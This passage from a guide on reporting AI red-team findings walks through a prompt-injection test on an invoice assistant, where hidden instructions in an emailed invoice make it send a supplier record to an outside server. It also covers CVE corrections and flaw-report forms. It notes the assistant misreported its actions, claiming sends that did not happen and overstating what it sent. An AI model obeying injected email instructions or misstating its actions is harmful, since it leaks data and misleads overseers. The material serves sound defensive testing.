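Other parts of the table are a synthesis of cases like Kang's and Eurostar's, not official requirements. OWASP recommends tests with harmless inputs, but mainly to check that the defences don't disrupt normal use, not as control runs. Japan AISI asks for a description of the "assumed risk", whereas the table separates the harm the tester demonstrated from the harm the tester expects. Matching one canary across several logs is also part of the synthesis.

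### Three labels for findings

Each finding should carry one of three labels, which are likewise a synthesis.

A *confirmed vulnerability* is supported by a record from outside the model that the event happened, and by evidence that it crossed a security boundary and could harm someone. An *unconfirmed observation* suggests a flaw but lacks part of that evidence. The report should name the missing part and who could supply it. *Hardening advice* recommends a change that would make the product safer, although nobody has shown that an attacker can currently cross a security boundary.

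The notebook in Gemini's error output is an unconfirmed observation, because only Google could check whether another user had sent it. Eurostar's editable chat history belongs under hardening advice. None of the labels applies to Kang's case, because the evidence was against the claim.

Frequency doesn't decide the label, and OWASP warns against dismissing rare outcomes with a high impact just because testers seldom see them.

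Clients sometimes ask why a report includes minor items. Sullivan (2025), in *Why is this Finding on my Pentest Report?*, says these items aren't filler and still have value when a test turns up nothing severe. That is reasonable, but the client should be able to see at a glance that they are advice, because ten recommendations under the heading "vulnerabilities" look like ten ways to break in.

A person should check the evidence before a severe finding gets the first label. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP's criteria for choosing a testing company include human verification of such findings as a core expectation. Japan AISI also warns that automated scans produce many false positives, which experts need to check by hand. The check is useful only if the person looks at the logs as well as the write-up.

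### A worked finding: the invoice assistant

Suppose the online shop also has an invoice assistant for its accounts staff. It reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, looks up supplier records and can send email. A tester suspects that a stranger could email hidden instructions to the mailbox and make the assistant send out a supplier's record, which only accounts staff should see.

The client authorizes a test on a copy of the system. The copy has the same model version, system prompt, tools and staff permissions as the live one, but every supplier in it is fictional. The tester knows the name of one supplier, Harrow Lane Paper, but can't see its record.

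The client and the tester agree in advance on 20 attack runs and 20 control runs, in random order. Each run goes as follows.

1. The client empties the mailbox, so that an old email can't affect the result. It then puts a new canary of 128 random bits in the bank reference field of Harrow Lane's record and checks that the value appears nowhere else.
2. The tester emails an invoice to the mailbox from outside. In an attack run, the email also contains hidden instructions to send Harrow Lane's record to an address on the tester's mail server. In a control run, it gives the same address as a contact for questions and contains no instructions.
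3. An employee signs in to a test account with ordinary staff permissions, starts a new conversation and asks for a summary of new invoices, in the same words every time.
4. The tester saves everything that reaches the mail server, and the client saves the logs.

After the last run, the tester gives the client a list of the values that arrived. The client reveals the canaries only after receiving it, so the tester can't have copied the values from the client's list.

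The correct canary arrived in 15 of the 20 attack runs and in none of the control runs. The records for run 7 look like this.

| Time (UTC) | Record | Entry | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:31:02 | Supplier database | Harrow Lane's bank reference set to 9f3c…a71e | Client |
| 10:32:10 | Incoming mail log | Tester's email delivered | Client |
| 10:33:05 | Application log | Test employee requests a summary, session 5e21 | Client |
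| 10:33:09 | Tool log | Session 5e21 looks up Harrow Lane; the result contains 9f3c…a71e | Client |
| 10:33:14 | Tool log | Session 5e21 sends an email to the outside address; the text contains 9f3c…a71e | Client |
| 10:33:16 | Receiving mail server | Email arrives containing 9f3c…a71e | Tester |

The canary appears in three places, and each is evidence for a different part of the attack. The database entry shows that the value was in a protected record and didn't come from the tester's email. The tool log shows that the assistant read that record and sent it out in the employee's session. The receiving server's entry shows that the message left the company and wasn't stopped by a mail filter. The company's clocks and the receiving server's may differ by a few seconds, so the client should compare them before relying on the order of events.

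The control runs rule out an innocent explanation, which is that the assistant normally emails a supplier's record to any contact address in an invoice. If the hidden instructions made no difference, the 15 runs with a leak would be a random 15 of the 40. The chance that all 15 would be attack runs is

(ways to choose 15 of the 20 attack runs) / (ways to choose 15 of all 40 runs) = 15,504 / 40,225,345,056

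or about 1 in 2.6 million. The random order matters because otherwise something else that changed during the day, such as a model update, could explain the difference.

The assistant's replies are unreliable evidence of what happened. In 13 attack runs, the assistant told the employee that it had sent supplier data. The canary arrived in 11 of those runs, and the tool log for the other two contains no email. In four more runs, the assistant sent the record without mentioning it. Counting successes from the replies alone would give 13, which is close to the true total of 15, but would be wrong about six of the 20 runs.

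### The same finding, written badly and well

In run 7, the assistant wrote that it had sent "all supplier records" to the address provided. A tester who relied on that statement might report:

> Critical: complete data theft through the invoice assistant. We emailed the assistant, and it confirmed that it had sent all supplier records to our server (see screenshot). An attacker can steal the company's entire supplier and customer database.

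The claim about all the records is based on a real vulnerability, but the tool log for run 7 contains only one lookup and one record. A client who checks the claim will find that it is false and may close the report without noticing the leak that did happen. Nobody tested customer data, and the assistant may not have access to it.

A corrected version limits each claim to its evidence:

> We confirmed that an email from outside can make the invoice assistant send a supplier's record out of the company. In 15 of 20 runs on the test copy, hidden instructions in an email made the assistant send the test supplier's record to an outside address when an employee asked for a summary of new invoices. In each of those 15 runs, the same canary appeared in the supplier record, the tool log and the receiving mail server. It did not reach the server in any of 20 control runs without the instructions.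 The attacker needs the mailbox's address and a supplier's name, but the employee does not have to click or approve anything. We infer that real suppliers' bank details are probably at risk, because the live assistant uses the same tools to read their records. We did not test other wordings of the attack, requests for several records at once, or the live system, which filters outgoing mail in a way that the copy does not.

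The attachments would contain the 40 raw emails, the conversations, the logs and the settings. The report should also give the interval for the true success rate, about 53% to 89%, and a severity score.

### The statement for managers

OWASP's *Reporting*, a page from its archived testing guide, recommends that a report suit both executives and technical staff. *Reporting and Communication* suggests that the summary for executives cover what the testers examined, what went wrong, what the company will do about it and whether the testing was thorough enough. For the invoice assistant, it could read:

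> In a test on a copy of our invoice system, an email from outside made the assistant send a fictional supplier's record out of the company in 15 of 20 attempts. No real supplier's data was involved. We do not yet know whether the live system's mail filter would stop this. We recommend switching off the assistant's ability to send email until we do.

Shorter versions easily become false. "Attackers can steal our supplier data" treats the inferred harm as proven. "Three in four attacks succeed" applies the rate for one email to every attack. Nobody can say "No supplier has been affected" until someone has searched the live system's logs for earlier attacks.

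A summary can also understate a problem. *Reporting and Communication* gives an unsourced example from an unnamed company, whose HR chatbot promised an employee a $50,000 raise. The first report called this a "Low Severity Text Glitch", and the company then spent $15,000 on legal fees to contest the promise.

Testers often can't judge such business costs. Japan AISI therefore has them describe the risk to the system and the managers responsible for it write the final report, including the effect on the business. It also recommends that the two groups check the testers' draft for factual errors. If a flaw is serious and urgent, they should share the information immediately, without waiting for the report.

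### How the client reproduces the finding

The client in this example already holds most of the evidence. Only the client has the supplier database, the tool log, the application log, the outgoing mail log and the full text the server gave the model. The tester has the original emails and the receiving server's records. An outside reporter working without a contract would have only the same evidence as the tester, and may have to label the finding an unconfirmed observation until the client searches its logs.

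Before running anything, the client can search its own logs for the 15 successful runs by time and session number. If the logs contain the lookups and the outgoing emails, the leaks happened, even if nobody can repeat them later.

The client's staff then repeat the attack with new canaries and their own receiving mail server. They should resend the original email files, because copying the visible text into a new message could drop the hidden instructions. Five attempts are enough for a first check of an attack that works this often.

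Next, the client adds Harrow Lane to the live system and makes a few attempts there to see whether the mail filter stops the leak. A temporary rule blocks email from the test account to any outside address except the client's own receiving server, in case the assistant sends a real supplier's record. If the canary arrives, the client can remove the live system from the list of what was not tested.

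The client can also test the software that approves tool calls separately from the model, as OWASP recommends, so that random variation in the model's output doesn't affect the result. To do this, the client can copy the email-sending request from run 7's log and submit it directly to that software with the test employee's permissions. If the software accepts the request, nothing prevents the leak when the model makes that request.

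Help Net Security reports that OWASP's criteria for testing companies also include logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack exactly. The client can use a replay to check what the tools do with the model's recorded requests, but needs new runs to see how often the model would make those requests again.

If the new attempts fail, the client should look for differences from the original test, such as a model update, a stored memory or a mail program that removes hidden text.

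### Retesting the fix

Suppose the programmers change the email tool so that it sends messages only to addresses in the supplier database. The tester resubmits the logged request from run 7, and the server refuses it. The tester then repeats the original attack 20 times. No canary arrives, and the tool log shows 14 refused emails.

Those refusals show that the hidden instructions still influence the model and that the server now stops the result. If the log contained no refusals, the attack might have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a spam filter that had begun to catch the tester's email. Running the attack against the unrepaired copy on the same day would help to distinguish such a failure from a working repair.

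The tester should also confirm that the assistant can still answer a genuine supplier, because a fix that stops all email would pass every test so far. OWASP recommends testing with normal requests in this way.

A dishonest supplier could still use hidden instructions to obtain a competitor's record after this fix, because the supplier's own address is in the database. To test this, the client creates a second fictional supplier, and the tester tries to have Harrow Lane's record sent to that supplier's listed address. If the canary arrives, the fix has only reduced the number of possible attackers. The server also needs to check that the record belongs to the recipient.

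If the client had only added a warning to the system prompt, 20 failed attacks would not be enough.

After the retest, the client can keep the attack as an automatic test for every new version. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, says the manual's final phase includes this step and writing a detection rule for each confirmed attack. Japan AISI adds that someone should remove the temporary test accounts and restore any defences the client relaxed for the test. Here, the client also needs to delete Harrow Lane from the live supplier database so that nobody tries to pay it.

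### Redacting and storing the evidence

The evidence record for a real flaw contains working attack instructions and may also contain a system prompt or people's private data. Japan AISI advises strict protection for the report itself because attackers could use it. It also advises setting a fixed period for keeping the records.

*Reporting and Communication* recommends replacing personal data in the report with labelled placeholders. Each value should have the same placeholder throughout, such as "customer A's phone number", so that the reader can follow it from one log to the next. A plain hash is a poor placeholder for a short value. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so someone with a good graphics card could hash all of them in seconds and find the match. Canaries can stay in the report because they are useless after the test.

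Redaction should happen on a copy. The client keeps the original, restricts access to it and records its hash, so that anyone who later doubts the redacted version can check that the original hasn't changed. If a programme's rules require the tester to delete strangers' data, as OpenAI's do, the client has to preserve the evidence in its own logs.

Anyone who uses a chatbot to summarize the logs also sends the evidence to that chatbot's provider. Help Net Security says clients should ask a testing company whether outside model providers receive their data, how long the company keeps it and who has access.

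### Standard forms for reporting AI flaws

A tester who finds a flaw in one model may have to report it to several companies, because similar models often share flaws. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), 34 researchers and practitioners proposed a standard AI Flaw Report for this purpose. The report identifies the system, the times, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates. If the flaw is in the model's output, they recommend adding statistics on how often the output appears for relevant prompts. A coordination centre would pass reports to everyone affected, and companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow their testing rules.

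Under the proposal, a "flaw" can be a safety problem as well as a security one. For example, bad mental health advice may cause serious harm without anyone crossing a security boundary.

In June 2026, some of the same people published a working version in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It is an open-source web form that produces one report for many recipients. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The table gives their counts for some of the forms.

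| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Accepts anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
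| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Only Google's and CERT's forms record whether the reporter has made the flaw public or plans to.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which fields appear next.

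The required fields identify the reporter and the system, classify and describe the flaw, and give its impact and the time. Reproduction steps, session identifiers, statistics and evidence files are optional, so the form could accept the weak write-up about the invoice assistant as a complete report. Making these fields optional was a deliberate compromise between the researchers who report flaws, who feared that a long form would put people off, and the companies, which wanted more detail. But the optional fields help a client tell a real flaw from an invented one, so a tester with a strong finding should fill them in, and put the control runs and the inferred impact in the description or an attached file.

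Longpre and colleagues print a sample report of an attack that recovered part of several OpenAI models. The form is complete, but it gives the flaw's prevalence only as "uncommon". A client would learn much more from a count, such as "the flaw appeared in 15 of 20 runs and in none of 20 control runs".

The researchers count 22 categories of information in FLARE-AI, more than in any of the 12 systems, though a reporting framework from the OECD comes close with 21. They chose the categories themselves, and the count doesn't measure whether reports are accurate. They say they haven't yet tested whether the form leads to more reports or faster triage, and that most of the organizations they consulted were in North America and Europe.

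FLARE-AI lets the reporter download the report without sending it, or choose recipients from dozens of companies, agencies and databases. Sending a sound report to all of them at once could save a lot of work, but reporting an invented flaw that way would waste the time of many triage teams, rather than just one as happened with curl. Reporters should therefore mark unconfirmed observations and keep a list of who received them, so that any later correction can reach the same people.

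## Correcting, downgrading and withdrawing a claim

A tester may learn that a finding is wrong only after reporting it, for example when the client's logs arrive or a programmer explains how the feature works. The table shows how to correct each kind of error, including in the finding's entry in the public CVE catalogue, if it has one.

| What the investigation shows | Correction to the report | CVE record |
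|---|---|---|
| The event never happened | Withdraw the finding and explain what produced the false evidence | The issuer can reject it |
| The event happened but crossed no security boundary | Keep the observation, but stop calling it a vulnerability | The issuer can reject it, or mark it as disputed if people disagree |
| The severity was overstated | Keep the finding and lower the rating | The issuer should correct it |
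| The available evidence can't settle the question | Call it an unconfirmed observation and name the missing evidence | The issuer can mark it as disputed |

Lowering the rating to "low" is wrong if the event never happened, even though it is less embarrassing than a withdrawal. An invented break-in has no severity, and engineers who see a low rating may still spend time looking for the flaw.

Even if the event crossed no boundary, it was real and may still deserve a fix. In his email of April 18, 2026, Stenberg describes confirming a vulnerability in curl, then deciding that it was "just a bug". The project hadn't published anything yet, so nobody outside it had to undo anything.

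Reports often overstate severity because they assume too much about what the attacker already has. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, defnull advises rating such a flaw again without the out-of-scope conditions. For example, if an attack on the shop's assistant requires control of an employee's account, the rating should cover only what the attack adds to that access.

The public evidence can't settle where hCaptcha's notebook came from, so it remains an unconfirmed observation.

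### Why a failed attempt doesn't refute a claim

Triage teams often close a report because they couldn't reproduce it. How much their failure shows depends on how often the attack would work if the flaw were real. Suppose a team thinks a report is as likely to be true as false, and then makes ten attempts that all fail. If a real flaw would let each attempt succeed with probability p, the chance that the flaw is real is now

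(1 − p)^10 / ((1 − p)^10 + 1)

If the attack works half the time, the failed attempts reduce the chance that the claim is true from 50% to 0.1%, so the team can be fairly confident that it is false. If the attack works 10% of the time, the chance is still 26%, and if it works 1% of the time, the chance is 47%. If the fault depended on something the team can't recreate, such as another customer's traffic, the attempts would have failed anyway and the chance stays at 50%. OpenAI's programme closed Uzonyi's report as "Not reproducible" and later reopened it.

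Refuting a claim means showing that the event did not or could not happen. Rapid7's *CVE-2025-15603* reproduces a good example. The record concerned Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, whose default secret key anyone could read in the source code. The vendor explained that every supported way of starting the program sets a different key before the relevant code loads, which anyone can check against the code.

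For the shop's assistant, comparable evidence would be a tool log with no lookup at the reported time, if the client has confirmed that the log records every lookup.

### Rejected and disputed CVE records

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), often the software's own developers, issue CVE numbers and maintain the records. Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since August 25, 2026, a CNA may reject a published record if it determines that no vulnerability exists, and must explain why. The record's state then changes from "published" to "rejected". A disputed record stays published but carries a "disputed" tag, which also requires an explanation. According to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the program's podcast, We Speak CVE, the tag can be temporary or indefinite. CNAs should correct any materially wrong information, even in rejected records.

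For example, GCVE's *CVE-2026-30916* (2026) shows a record that its issuer published on March 9 and rejected on March 20. The issuer had found that the behaviour was outside the project's threat model, the set of attacks the project tries to prevent.

A CVE number is weak evidence that a vulnerability exists. Under CVE rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign a number anyway so that people can discuss the issue. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed the rising volume of unconfirmed reports, including AI-assisted ones. One idea was to show separately whether a claim has been validated and whether anyone disputes it. This would help because a claim that nobody has checked or contested currently carries no warning.

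Rejection after publication is rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counted 40,480 CVE records for 2025. CNAs had rejected 103 of them after publication, 18 of them after a dispute, and another 120 were still marked as disputed. runZero suggests that the process may be too laborious for most people to bother with, so these low numbers don't show that the other records are correct.

The CVE Program (2022) originally gave CNAs three business days to acknowledge a dispute and five more to decide it, with extensions possible. People could also dispute a record that had too little information to re-create the vulnerability. The programme updated this policy in July 2025 after complaints that the process felt like a "black box" (CVE Program, *CVE Announce*, 2025).

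Disputes can still take months. On February 12, 2026, Stenberg wrote that a reporter was appealing curl's refusal to assign a CVE number to a bug it had fixed. In *a CVE dispute*, he describes how MITRE, the non-profit handling the appeal, repeatedly asked curl for its reasons. On June 24, MITRE decided not to assign one. Fixing a bug doesn't prove it was a vulnerability, a point the 2022 policy also makes.

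Sampaio (2025), who works on product security at Red Hat, complained on a public mailing list that disputes often stay open permanently and that the damage is hard to reverse once a claim is public. He proposed a separate, lower-level identifier for issues that are worth knowing about but don't qualify for a CVE number.

Notes from coordinators can change too. The CERT Coordination Center published its note on the two jailbreaks on April 25, 2025, and last revised it four days later. The note gives both dates and a revision number, but doesn't list the changes. Its description includes DeepSeek among the services affected by both jailbreaks, but its vendor table marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of them. The note doesn't show whether or how the center resolved this discrepancy.

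### Copies that outlive a withdrawal

Many companies copy CVE records into their own databases, and a rejection may never reach those copies. Open WebUI's *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases* tracks 26 rejected records about its software. On October 30, 2026, Positive Technologies still showed all 26 as active, Vulmon showed 20 and SentinelOne showed nine. Rapid7 had marked all 26 as rejected. Open WebUI would benefit if these entries disappeared, but anyone can check them against the official records.

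AI-written summaries can make the problem worse. Open WebUI's *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs* describes a BaseFortify database page that marks CVE-2024-7959 as rejected but also includes a generated summary of how an attacker could exploit it. According to Open WebUI, this happens because the severity score and affected versions often remain in a rejected entry, while only a sentence in the description reports the withdrawal. Another database, Vulners, published generated advice to upgrade to a patched version that does not exist.

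The official record of a rejected or withdrawn CVE number may give little explanation. The entry for *CVE-2024-7959* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, records only that the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) rejected or withdrew the number.

A security advisory, which tells users about a flaw and what to do about it, is even harder to take back once it has reached them. PortSwigger's *Invalid CVE saga highlights potential problems in the automated vulnerability alert process* describes an earlier case in which GitHub agreed to stop sending alerts about an invalid CVE but had no way to retract the ones it had already sent. Open WebUI makes the same point about social media posts announcing a CVE. A publisher who withdraws an advisory should therefore leave the page up and add the reason for the withdrawal, so that people who follow an old link find the correction. VulDB, a vulnerability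 database that also issues CVE numbers, adds the objector's reasoning to entries it marks as disputed.

### Correcting the invoice report

Suppose the tester of the invoice assistant sent the client the bad version of the finding and, with the client's permission, published a summary. The client then finds that the tool log contradicts the claim about the entire database. The correction could go as follows.

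1. The tester and the client keep the original report, conversations and logs unchanged, and stop any automatic deletion. The tester lists everyone who received the report.
2. The tester tells the client the same day which claim is in doubt and which still stands. The client might otherwise warn every customer about a theft that didn't happen, or turn the assistant's email back on because it thinks the whole report was false.
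3. Someone who didn't write the report checks each claim separately. The logs confirm the leak of single records and contradict the theft of the whole database. Nobody tested access to customer data.
4. The tester amends the severity and records the reason.
5. The tester adds a dated correction to the top of the public summary, at its original address, and changes the headline. Silently replacing the text would leave people who have the old version unaware that it was wrong.
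6. The tester sends the correction to everyone on the list, and the client tells anyone who acted on the report what they can undo.
7. The tester looks for the same mistake in other findings, which here means any number taken from the assistant's replies.

In step 4, the CVSS calculation is the same as for the customer who could read everyone's orders, except that this attack needs no account (0.85 instead of 0.62) and works only after an employee asks for a summary (0.62 instead of 0.85). These differences cancel out, so even the theft that the tester claimed would score 6.5, well short of critical. If the client considers one record per email a limited loss, the harm value falls from 3.595 to 1.412 (6.42 × 0.22) and the score falls to 4.3.

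The public correction could read:

> Correction, March 12: We wrote that an attacker could steal the company's entire supplier and customer database. We had no evidence for this and relied on the assistant's own statement that it had sent all supplier records. The logs show that it sent one fictional supplier's record in each of 15 test runs. That leak is real, and the assistant's email remains switched off. We have lowered the severity from critical to medium.

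Recipients also have to recognize the message as genuine. In the mailing-list discussion that Sampaio joined, Olle Johansson of Kamailio, a free program for routing internet phone calls, said a core developer had mistaken a real vulnerability notice for spam. The notice was vague, did not name Kamailio and came from an unfamiliar server. A correction should therefore name the product and the original finding, and come from the same address as the first report.

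### A retreat from 2024

No well-documented case is known of someone publicly withdrawing a vulnerability claim about a language-model feature because the model had made up the evidence. The rejected Open WebUI records concern a language-model product, but they don't show that the reporters relied on model output. Companies usually handle bad reports in private, and a tester whose claim has failed has little reason to publicize the failure.

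In March 2024, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote on X that, with "trivial prompting", Claude Opus had identified a recently published vulnerability in ordinary software. He also shared the model's analysis. According to the technology news site The Stack, Sean Heelan, who has a doctorate in automatic exploit generation, gave the model the two source files needed to find the flaw, CVE-2023-0266. The model didn't mention the real flaw and reported one that did not exist.

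Clinton replied that the task needed some prompt engineering and that the model found the problem "about half of the time". Heelan answered that the analysis Clinton had shared was about something else, which didn't appear to be a bug. On March 11, Clinton wrote that his post had been "written for a broad, non-expert audience" and apologized for the "churn".

In the statements that The Stack quotes, Clinton narrowed the claim but did not withdraw it. He responded as if he had only overstated how easily the model found the flaw, but Heelan had objected that the model had not found it at all. A full correction would have said that the shared analysis did not describe CVE-2023-0266. Models have since become far better at finding vulnerabilities, but that doesn't make the 2024 analysis correct.

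### When to publish

Publishing early and waiting both have costs, which fall on different people.

| | Publishing before anyone has checked | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Staff may chase a flaw that doesn't exist, or attackers may learn of a real one before the fix | A real flaw may stay open because nobody feels pressure to fix it |
| Users | They may abandon a safe product, or become victims of a real attack | They keep giving private data to a feature that may leak it |
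| Tester | A false claim damages the tester's reputation | Someone else may publish first, and the logs that could prove the claim may expire |
| Vendor of the model or software | It may lose customers over a false claim, or rush out a bad fix | Its other clients remain exposed to a real flaw |

A tester should promptly warn the client in private, even if the finding is unconfirmed, because doing so has little downside. Publication should normally wait until someone has checked the event using evidence from outside the model.

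The wait for confirmation needs a limit because companies sometimes don't answer. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* reports that Pen Test Partners reached Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn nearly four weeks after its first message. A tester can set a publication date in the first message. If nobody has confirmed the finding by then, the tester can publish it as an unconfirmed observation, without the working attack.

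Early publication helps users most when they can do something about the flaw. People who run Open WebUI on their own machines can switch it off or install a fix. Users of a company's chatbot have to wait for the company to fix the flaw, although they can stop typing private information into the chatbot.

Publishing early can also improve the assessment if outsiders can check the claim. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg can invite comments on curl's public reports because anyone can compare the reports with the code. Outsiders can't inspect the shop's order system, so publishing an unchecked claim about its assistant would expose the shop to most of the drawbacks of early publication without this benefit.

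A tester who publishes too early may have very little time to correct a mistake before it spreads. Once a CNA has publicly disclosed a CVE number, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. Other databases can then start copying the record.
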